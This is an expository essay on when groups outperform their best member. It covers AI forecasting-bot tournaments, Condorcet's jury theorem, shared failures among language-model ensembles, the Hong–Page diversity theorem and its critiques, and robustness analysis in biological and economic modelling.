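Metaculus also runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete with each other and with a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts by taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numerical ones. It chose the bots for each team by their results on the questions the professionals had not answered, which avoids picking a team and testing it on the same data.

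A score of zero means that a team of bots was as accurate as the professionals, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, and the differences among them were too small to distinguish from noise. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 members.

The summer 2026 results show the same pattern more clearly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26, a difference from the professionals that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The selected team of bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots have improved a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar convergence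 on a separate set of questions.

A growing team must eventually include weaker bots, which raises the average error. If their forecasts also resemble those already in the team, diversity doesn't rise enough to compensate. In the spring tournament, more than a third of the bots were Metaculus's own, which ran different language models with essentially the same prompt. The median protects a team against a few wild forecasts, but not when most of the bots are mediocre in similar ways.

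Combining good forecasters still helps. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, yet the team of ten bots was statistically level with the team of professionals. Metaculus suggests that future tests use bots that are both strong and complementary, instead of adding them in order of score. One developer had already tried something similar in spring. Their bot, which finished 11th and was the highest-placed open-source entry, takes the median forecast of several leading language models, including Grok, which the developer added because Grok's errors had a low correlation with those of the others.

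## When a varied group beats its best member

Averaging works only when one answer can lie between two others. There is nothing halfway between "guilty" and "innocent", or between two options in a multiple-choice exam. A group can still beat its best member on such questions. Its members can vote, so that the majority overrules anyone who is mistaken, or they can take turns, so that one continues from where another got stuck.

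### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the case for voting. Suppose three voters each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 90.1%.

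Condorcet's theorem assumes that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%. If the voters are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. For example, three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

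The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but doesn't make their errors independent if they rely on the same evidence. For example, one convincing liar in the witness box can fool a whole jury.

A theorist can restore independence by treating cases with misleading evidence as a separate group. Within that group, knowing that one juror is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. But jurors are probably wrong more often than right in those cases, so the competence condition fails instead. Suppose jurors get 80% of straightforward questions right and 30% of misleading ones, and a fifth of all questions are misleading. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall.

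| Voters | Majority right, errors independent | Majority right, a fifth of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right on the straightforward questions and more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones. Beyond 13 voters, the harm slightly outweighs the gain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer, which makes the theorem hard to apply to them.

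### Questions that every member gets wrong

The *co-failure rate* is the share of cases on which every member of an ensemble is wrong. Any rule that picks one member's answer must be wrong on those cases, so if the co-failure rate is β, the rule can be right at most 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to plain and weighted votes. It also applies to routers, which send each question to the model that seems most suitable, and to cascades, which try a cheap model first and then a better one if the first model's confidence seems low.

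Such a rule can beat the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β, the share of questions that all the models get wrong. For example, if the best model fails on 16% of questions and all the models fail on the same 5%, a perfect rule would gain 11 percentage points.

With three or more models, it is impossible to estimate β from the correlations between pairs, which researchers often report. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent, so any two are both wrong on a quarter of questions. At least three different patterns of error fit this description.

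| Equally common kinds of question, by who is wrong | Co-failure rate | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody; A and B; A and C; B and C | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| all eight combinations | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| all three; A only; B only; C only | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

The correlations are zero in every row, yet the co-failure rate ranges from 0 to 1/4. The vote does best where the ceiling is lowest. In the top row, at least one member is always right, but the other two usually outvote it. In the bottom row, the errors are concentrated on one kind of question, so the majority is right on all the others. A low co-failure rate therefore shows that a perfect selector could do well, but not that voting will work.

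### How often 67 language models fail together

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, while a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, would have scored 94.8%.

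A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a rate of only about 2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs of models and got worse as the pool grew. Chen explains this with a simple formula. Suppose that a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability *a*. Then the co-failure rate for *m* models is:

β = π + (1 − π)*a*ᵐ

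As *m* grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving π. If π is 5% and *a* is 20%, three models fail together on 5.8% of questions and ten fail together on 5.0%. Adding more models barely lowers that rate. Shared errors also limit how much averaging can reduce error.

Some of these questions may be faulty rather than hard, because a wrong answer key would mark every model's correct answer as wrong. With only 17 failures, a few faulty questions would matter a good deal.

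The format of the questions matters even more. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then asked 79 such questions without the answer options, and every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). A panel of language models graded these free-text answers, so some of the failures might be grading errors. But multiple choice also hides failures, since at least one model in a large pool will usually guess correctly.

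The same problem affects a result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answer and that voting fails to recover it. However, if 15 people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% is almost no evidence of collective knowledge.

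The paper's explanation of why the vote did badly is more convincing. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The average model scored about 75%. A majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have been correct about 98% of the time, but the models' shared mistakes removed most of that advantage.

There were only five questions that all 15 models failed, and several of those look unfair. One required a document the researchers hadn't supplied, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

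### Why a vote often loses to the best model

A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The vote corrects the best model when it is wrong and both others are right, which happens on 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9%, of questions. It overrules the best model when it is right and both others are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1%. The vote therefore scores 86.8%, 3.2 points worse than the best model alone.

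The vote would be as accurate as the best model alone if the two weaker models were each right 75% of the time. An accuracy of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, so two such models agreeing give odds of 9 to 1, the same as the best model's 90%.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) uses this division into rescues and damage to predict when combining two models will help. In tests of ten open-weight models, the plain correlation between two models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in the gain from combining them. A version adjusted for the models' accuracy explained 67% on the dataset used to fit the prediction. Two models can have a low correlation because one is much worse than the other, and the worse model then rescues very little.

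Chen's results show the same problem on a larger scale. Across all 455 possible teams of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored an average of 10 points lower than the team's best member on a hard test, and 2 points lower on an easier mixture of tests.

Mixing helped when the models were about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among them with votes among repeated answers from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. With three answers per vote, the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 random divisions of the data. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, its lead was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

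A router could in principle avoid the damage by choosing the right model for each question. Chen tried four routers on the easier tests, and the best captured only 9% of the possible gain, a result indistinguishable from zero. One router, a language model given descriptions of every candidate's strengths, sent every question to the model with the best overall score. A question's wording seems to contain little information about which model will get it right.

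### Taking turns

The co-failure ceiling applies to groups that choose among finished answers. A group whose members improve each other's unfinished work can solve problems that none of them can solve alone. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains from variety in problem-solving to combining tools in this way, not to the spreading of risk that makes an investment portfolio safer.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four possible solutions, *a* to *d*, of which *d* is the best. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

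| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

From *a*, solver 1 gets to *b* and stops. Solver 2 takes over and reaches *c*, and then solver 1 finishes at *d*. No solver reaches *d* alone from *a* or *b*, so if all four starts are equally common, the co-failure rate is 50%. But solvers 1 and 2 succeed from every start when they take turns. Solver 3 is as good as solver 2 on average but adds nothing, because it gets stuck everywhere solver 1 does.

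### The Hong–Page simulation

Hong and Page (2004) simulated this process in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three different jumps, each between 1 and 12 places, and tries them in a fixed order. If a jump leads to a higher value, the solver moves there and continues. It stops when none of its three jumps leads to a higher value.

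On a circle of 200 points, for example, a solver with jumps of 1, 4 and 11 that starts at point 194 first checks point 195. If 195 is worse than 194, it checks 198. If 198 is better than 194, it moves there and checks 11 places ahead, at point 9.

There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value they reached alone, and then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. Team members took turns until none of them could find an improvement. The researchers also repeated the test with larger teams and with jumps of up to 20 places. These are their averages over 50 runs:

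| Team size | Longest jump | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams won every comparison, which Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". But the solvers hardly differed in ability. In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 and the ten random ones 85.6, so picking at random lowered the average individual score by only 1.5 points.

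The random team wins because its solvers are more varied, as data from one of the result's critics show. In October 2014 Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, reproduced the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and listed the members of two teams, with jumps of up to 20 places. Her ten best solvers use only 10 different jumps between them, because many are near-copies. Three, for instance, use 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Her ten random solvers use 19 of the 20 possible jumps.

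A team stops only at a point better than every other point its members can check. Since the values are random, a single solver would get stuck at a given point with probability 1/4, the ten best solvers with probability 1/11, and the ten random solvers with probability 1/20.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which is the source of many of the stronger claims about diversity. It assumes a finite set of solvers who all value solutions in the same way and never make a solution worse. Its other main assumptions are:

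- every solver sometimes fails to find the best solution
- at every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on
- one solver is better on average than all the others

Solvers are then drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N* for which a random team of *N*₁ solvers does better than a team of the *N*₁ individually best solvers out of *N*.

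Thompson explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include every face, so a team of fifty random solvers contains all six kinds and always finds the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will include solver 1 well over fifty times, so the best fifty solvers are all copies of solver 1. They get stuck in the same places, so this team sometimes fails to find the best solution.

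Thompson first objects that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have equal values, solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything. The theorem is easy to repair by assuming that all values differ.

A more damaging objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes doesn't, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem also doesn't apply to hiring, although Page had applied it to choosing two hundred employees from thousands. An employer can't hire multiple copies of one applicant, and the theorem doesn't cover teams that contain only some of the available kinds of solver.

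Thompson adds that the theorem doesn't explain the simulation, which doesn't meet its assumptions. Everybody who reaches the second-best point on the circle gets stuck there unless the best point is within 20 places ahead. On a circle of 2,000 points, the best point is that close only about 1% of the time.

Romaniega lists ten assumptions, including an unlimited supply of copies of each solver, and argues that the one labelled "diversity" requires ability. That assumption guarantees that whenever one solver is stuck, another is good enough to make progress. Romaniega then drops the assumption of unlimited copies, changes some others and proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumptions, but it doesn't show that ability matters more in real groups.

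Romaniega also criticizes Landemore, who used the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions than small groups of experts. The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on what counts as an improvement, but citizens often disagree about this.

### What defenders can still claim

Hong and Page had anticipated the objection that the best solvers in their theorem are copies of one another. They wrote in 2004 that the best solvers are identical only because that version of the theorem is simple and finite, and that in a more general version they are merely similar. This partly answers the objection, but a theorem can't show how similar top performers are in a real profession, which is an empirical question.

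Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the typical random team. This is a good objection to the score, which compares two solvers' jumps position by position. Solvers with jumps (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6) therefore count as completely different, even though they get stuck at the same points.

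A better measure of diversity would count the different jumps a team has, and by that count Thompson's own random team is far more diverse than her best team. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, attribute the success of diverse groups to the wider range of solutions they consider. Singer first gave this explanation in 2019, and the lists of jumps support it.

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends Hong and Page's model on the more modest ground that it shows it is not true by definition that the best individuals make the best team. Picking the best individuals works for a relay team, where the coach should choose the fastest runners, and many people assume it works for every team. Football provides a counterexample that needs no mathematics, since eleven excellent goalkeepers would lose to an ordinary team.

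It is still unclear how often diversity beats ability in practice. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that the models give no reliable evidence of when this happens. One reason is that the models assign values to points at random, so a solver can't learn anything about a point from its neighbours and can't develop real expertise. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that ability usually matters more than diversity on difficult technical problems.

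Taking turns is not always the best way to use a varied group. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared it with letting everyone work alone and keeping the best solution. The better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

The result still gives a useful rule for choosing teams. A group that takes turns gets stuck only where all its members are stuck, so a new member's value depends on how many of those places they can get past. A test taken alone doesn't measure that. The rule works only if the group can recognise an improvement. Hong and Page's solvers always can, because they read the exact value of every point.

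### Mixed teams of language models

Language models usually have no such values to read, so a person or program has to judge which answer is better. This may explain a disagreement about mixed teams. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that blending answers from different models beat any single model. In later tests of a method called Self-MoA, blending several answers from one strong model worked better still.

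Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the outcome depends on the selector, the procedure that turns several answers into one. Let *M* be the average quality of a mixed team's answers, *O* the average quality of its best answer on each task, and *B* the quality of the best model working alone. A selector that picks at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The mixed team beats the best model when the selector's score is above:

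(*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

For example, if *M* is 74, *O* is 86 and *B* is 80, the selector must score above 0.5. A weaker team raises this threshold, and a more varied team lowers it by raising *O*. The formula assumes that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose between.

The researchers tested this on 42 tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction. The main mixed team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of three other models picked the best of the team's answers, the team's own members voted on them, or a model blended all three. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, counting ties as half. In the first column of results, the models on the panel also scored the panel's choices. The last column uses two independent judges.

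| Team | Selector | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Panel | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Blend | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Panel | 92.9% | 72.6% |

When independent judges scored the answers, the main differences between the set-ups shrank by 53% to 67%, so much of the original gap came from judges approving of their own choices. The ranking barely changed, and blending did worse than a single answer under both sets of judges, perhaps because it mixes the best answer with inferior ones.

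Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that the quality of the selector may matter more than the variety of the candidates. In the independent scores, picking one candidate beat blending them by 30 points, which supports this conclusion. But replacing a vote with a panel gained about as much (10.5 points) as replacing copies of one model with different models (11.1 points), and neither change helped without the other.

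The independent judges called all 756 comparisons between the copies of Opus and the single answer ties. That is surprising for long answers generated with some randomness, and the judges may have missed small differences. Chen found that repeated answers from one model sometimes differ in whether they are right.

The last row is also odd, because Haiku is a much weaker model than the GPT-5.4 it replaced. The researchers suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. But a weak answer doesn't improve the best one available, so the gain must come either from Haiku sometimes writing the best answer or from the panel making fewer mistakes. They had not planned this comparison, and it needs repeating.

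A selector must also decide when to keep a good answer. In *Agreement Before Diversity*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a trusted answer if two further trusted samples agree with it, and otherwise replacing it with one that combines the work of different models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 132 answers passed this test. Keeping them was better than replacing them on 13 questions and worse on 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time. On a coding test, only three answers passed, so the rule had little effect.

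### The philosophical case for many AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, make a broader argument for varied groups. They object that AI companies, benchmark designers and even safety researchers mostly think in terms of one extremely capable system. They argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from communities, and that breakthroughs by AI will too.

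Researchers give three reasons why a varied group can beat its best member. It searches more of the possible solutions. It is slower to settle on a wrong answer that looks promising. It can also divide up work that is hard for one researcher to combine, with some members sticking closely to the evidence while others pursue long shots.

Their best example is the cause of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and most researchers blamed excess acid. A few kept working on the bacterial theory, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced the evidence that confirmed it. A vote among specialists in 1960 would have given the wrong answer, and adding more specialists would have made the majority larger. The minority view eventually prevailed because an experiment could show which theory was right.

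Singer and Garzino Demo also expect groups of AI agents to avoid some of the problems of human diversity, such as personal friction and slow communication. That is plausible, but the mixed teams above had a different problem: they struggled to recognise the best answer once somebody had produced it. The argument is therefore strongest in fields where a test can show which answer is right, as it did for ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts, but the theorem doesn't establish that much.

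They suggest creating variety by adding randomness to a model's answers, giving copies of it different roles, or using models with different training data and designs. They consider the last the deepest kind of variety, and they warn that a model criticising its own answers will usually have the same blind spots it had when writing them. Using models from different companies may not create enough variety. On Chen's easier tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different ones. On the harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

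## Agreement among models that simplify differently

When several language models agree, it is hard to see why. A mathematical model is easier to inspect because its builder can list the assumptions and change them one at a time. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, turned this into a method for deciding which results to trust, and philosophers of science still disagree about what the method can show.

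### Levins's proposal

A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even if a computer could solve the equations, the solution would mean nothing to its readers. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argues that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision and use models that specify only whether one quantity rises or falls with another.

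Every such model contains *idealisations*, assumptions that modellers know are false but make to keep the model simple. A result might come from one of these instead of from the biology. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a core biological assumption but simplify in different ways. A result that all of them imply is a *robust result*, one that survives when the assumptions or methods behind it change. Levins meant this when he described truth as the intersection of independent lies, a line that Page likes to quote.

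His main example is the claim that species evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions when their environment is unpredictable. One of his models gives a species a fixed amount of tolerance to divide among conditions. Suppose that 70% of years are wet and 30% are dry, in no predictable order. A population multiplies from year to year, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its fitness:

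0.7 log *W*(wet) + 0.3 log *W*(dry)

If the two fitnesses must add up to a fixed total, their weighted geometric mean is highest when they are in the ratio 70 to 30, so the species should tolerate both conditions. If each animal instead met both conditions many times in its life, the ordinary average would matter, and the species should specialise entirely in the wet condition. Conditions therefore favour broad tolerance when they are unpredictable, not merely when they vary.

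Another model drops the fixed total and lets an animal suited to one condition do fairly well in a similar one. Both models assume that evolution moves towards the best outcome, so Levins adds a third, in which a single gene has two variants, to check that inheritance doesn't prevent evolution from reaching that outcome. All three support the claim.

Levins contrasts this with a fragile claim, that species with a high growth rate *r* have smaller populations on average. Two quite different kinds of model imply it because they share an assumption that their builders hadn't noticed, that a high *r* also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds what its environment can support. A small change can reverse the claim. In the standard logistic equation, a population *x* grows at the rate *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the number the environment can support. If outside predators also remove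 animals at a rate of *p* per head, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). With *p* at 0.2, a species with an *r* of 0.5 settles at 60% of *K*, and one with an *r* of 1 settles at 80%.

### The Volterra principle

Philosophers usually discuss the method through a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s. If *V* is the number of prey and *P* the number of predators, the model is:

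d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the prey's growth rate without predators, *a* measures how readily a predator catches prey, *b* is the number of predator births per prey eaten, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Setting both equations to zero gives the equilibrium:

*P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*)

The populations cycle around this equilibrium for ever, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by *V* gives the prey's per-capita growth rate, *r* − *aP*. Over a full cycle the prey return to the number they started from, so this rate must average zero, and the average of *P* must be *r*/*a*. The same argument works for *V*.

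Now suppose that a farmer sprays a poison that kills both species at a rate of δ per head, with δ smaller than *r*. The prey's growth rate falls to *r* − δ and the predators' death rate rises to *m* + δ, so the averages become:

*P* = (*r* − δ)/*a* and *V* = (*m* + δ)/(*ab*)

A poison that initially kills some of both predators and prey makes predators rarer and prey *more* common in the long run, a result known as the Volterra principle. Predators that die faster need more food to keep up their numbers, so their population stops shrinking only once prey have become more plentiful.

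*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) checks whether the principle holds under more realistic assumptions. One change limits the prey's habitat by multiplying *r* by (1 − *V*/*K*). Another lets predators get full. In the basic model, each predator eats *aV* prey, with no upper limit. In the modified model, it eats *c*(1 − *e*^(−*aV*/*c*)), which never exceeds *c*. The principle holds under both changes. The table shows this for one set of values (*r* = 1, *m* = 0.5, *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1, *K* = 2,000, *c* = 10) and a poison with δ = 0.2. In the last row, predators also kill or starve each other when crowded, at a rate of 0.02*P* per predator.

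| Model | Prey, without and with poison | Predators, without and with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 → 700 | 100 → 80 |
| Limited habitat | 500 → 700 | 75 → 45 |
| Limited habitat, predators get full | 693 → 1,204 | 91 → 34 |
| Basic, with crowded predators | 2,500 → 2,300 | 100 → 80 |

The endless cycles, the model's best-known feature, are fragile. With even a slight limit on habitat, they die away and the populations settle down.

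The principle itself fails in the last row. Poison thins out the predators, so they harm each other less, and this helps them more than the poison hurts them. The survivors can then get by on fewer prey. Prey per predator still rises, from 25 to about 29, so a weaker version of the principle holds. The weaker version also fails if nest sites fix the number of predators, because the poison then reduces only the prey.

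Weisberg therefore states the principle conditionally. Other things being equal, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Crowding and nest sites each make this condition false.

### Is agreement evidence about the world?

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that comparing models involves no data, so it can't confirm anything about nature. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, a modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. In the first case, anything the models all imply must also be true. In the other two cases, their agreement guarantees nothing. Idealised models are all false, so the method seems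 to fail for the models Levins wanted to use it on.

*Robustness analysis*, a review by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), uses a model of segregated cities to illustrate the problem. Residents in the model care about neighbours within a certain distance, and a modeller might find that a result holds whatever that distance is. This guarantees the result for real cities only if one version of the model is correct, and every version could be wrong about something other than distance.

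Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that models are partly true and partly false. Each combines a core, *C*, which the modeller believes or wants to test, with a part that varies between models (*V*₁, *V*₂ and so on). If *C* implies a result *R* when combined with either *V*₁ or *V*₂, then *C* implies *R* whenever at least one of them holds. If the variable parts cover every possibility, *C* implies *R* by itself. Observation is still necessary to choose a plausible core and to test what follows from it.

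This is a good answer to the logical objection, but a handful of examples never covers every possibility. For the Volterra principle, a proof can do better. Let *g*(*V*) be the prey's growth rate per head, which stays level or falls as prey become more crowded. Let *f*(*V*) be the number of prey each predator eats, which rises with *V*. At equilibrium:

- for predators, *bf*(*V*) = *m* + δ
- for prey, *f*(*V*)*P* = (*g*(*V*) − δ)*V*

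A stronger poison raises the right-hand side of the first equation, so *V* must rise. Combining the two equations gives the number of predators per prey animal:

*P*/*V* = *b*(*g*(*V*) − δ)/(*m* + δ)

The numerator falls and the denominator rises, so there are fewer predators per prey animal. The number of predators also falls if the equilibrium is stable. This argument covers every growth curve and feeding curve of the right general shape, including ones nobody has tried. It doesn't cover populations that keep cycling, because their averages may differ from the equilibrium values. A more general proof by Tim Räz assumes a condition that makes the averages equal the equilibrium values.

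A proof of this kind shows only that the core leads to the result. Weisberg accepts this, saying that comparing models identifies robust theorems but doesn't confirm them. The theorems get their support from what he calls low-level confirmation, the past success of the same kind of mathematics in representing the same kind of thing. For example, biologists have good evidence that differential equations can describe populations, so they can expect a real population with the right structure to behave as the equations imply.

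Somebody still has to check whether a particular lake or field has that structure. Weisberg suggests a shortcut when data are scarce: if a sufficiently varied set of models all share a structure, the real system very probably has it too. That inference seems too strong, since the models share the structure only because modellers put it into all of them.

### Are the lies independent?

Economists also swap one unrealistic assumption for another and check whether the result still holds. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) defends this practice by distinguishing substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a model is about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. For example, some models of economic geography imply that firms cluster together when transport is cheap, large-scale production is efficient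 and firms have strong market power. The result holds whether the models assume that the cost of transport rises in proportion to distance or that a share of the goods "melts" on the way like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but they are unlikely to have produced the same error if they are false in unrelated ways.

Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, reply that robustness analysis can discover hypotheses but not confirm them, because some false assumptions always remain. In one model of how forests change, the modeller tested the assumption that new trees instantly replace dead ones, but left other false assumptions untested. They also doubt that the false assumptions are independent, since modellers choose assumptions that give the result they want and often work within a single mathematical framework.

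In their response, *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) concede that agreement among models adds no new data and is worth little unless the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. But they point out that every model keeps some idealisations, so if models had to be free of them, nobody could learn about causes from any model. They add that although a scientist may want to protect a favourite result, rivals have every reason to look for an assumption that breaks it.

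In a more demanding test, Weisberg and Reisman recovered the Volterra principle from simulations of individual animals, which don't use the original equations. Houkes and colleagues note that agreement across such different frameworks is hard to find, and that failures to agree may be more useful. For example, when one group couldn't reproduce an earlier result about how communication among scientists affects what they learn, it identified the assumptions responsible for the difference.

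Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, makes the stronger objection that the required independence is impossible in principle. As Harris reconstructs the economists' argument, it requires that, if *R* is true of the real world, learning that one model implies *R* does not change the probability that another model implies it. But the models share a core, so if one implies *R*, the other is more likely to as well.

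Harris contrasts this with weighing yourself on several scales from different makers. If they all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that you weigh 300 pounds, because your weight causes the readings. No similar causal link connects the world to a model's output. Harris also tries a weaker condition, which assumes that *C* does cause *R*, and finds that it usually fails too, because models tend to share many of their other idealisations.

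A later reply, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, accepts that robust models violate the original condition and that something other than truth could explain their agreement. This seems right. The shared core makes Levins's method useful, but it also means that the models are not independent sources of evidence.

### Ruling out other explanations of the agreement

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new model is useful if it can rule out another explanation of the earlier results. This account does not require independence, so the new model can be nearly identical to the earlier ones as long as it changes the assumption in doubt.

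Suppose a biologist has seen the Volterra principle only in the basic model. They think there is a 50% chance that it comes from the way predators and prey depend on each other, a 30% chance that it comes from the assumption that predators never get full, and a 20% chance that it comes from some other simplification. A second model, in which predators do get full, gives the same result. That rules out the second explanation, so the probability of the first rises to 50/70, or 71%. A third model with another feeding curve would add almost nothing, but one that limited the prey's habitat might rule out some of the remaining 29%.

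This explains why small changes can matter and why many models can be worth little more than two. But the 71% is the probability that the core produces the result in the models, not that the principle holds in a field.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that this gap defeats Schupbach's account for many groups of models. Suppose two climate models represent clouds in incompatible ways, and both put climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) above 2 °C. The real climate's sensitivity can't explain these outputs by itself. The explanation must also include the claim that both models are adequate for this question, and not by luck.

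A scientist who thinks that at most one of the two cloud schemes can be adequate has to reject that explanation. One who thinks the difference between the schemes is irrelevant expects the models to agree anyway, so their agreement rules nothing out. Harris concludes that the account also doesn't help a scientist who is unsure, because being unsure here only means being undecided between these two positions.

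However, agreement between the models can help someone who is undecided judge which position is right. Suppose they give each position an even chance, and expect the two models to agree half the time if the cloud scheme matters and every time if it doesn't. When the models agree, the probability that the scheme doesn't matter rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both models could still be wrong about the real climate for another reason.

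Harris also describes a case in which agreement is clearly good evidence. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. If everyone names the same suspect without conferring, the real witness must have named that suspect. This is Orzack and Sober's favourable case, where at least one source is known to be right, but modellers rarely know this about their models.

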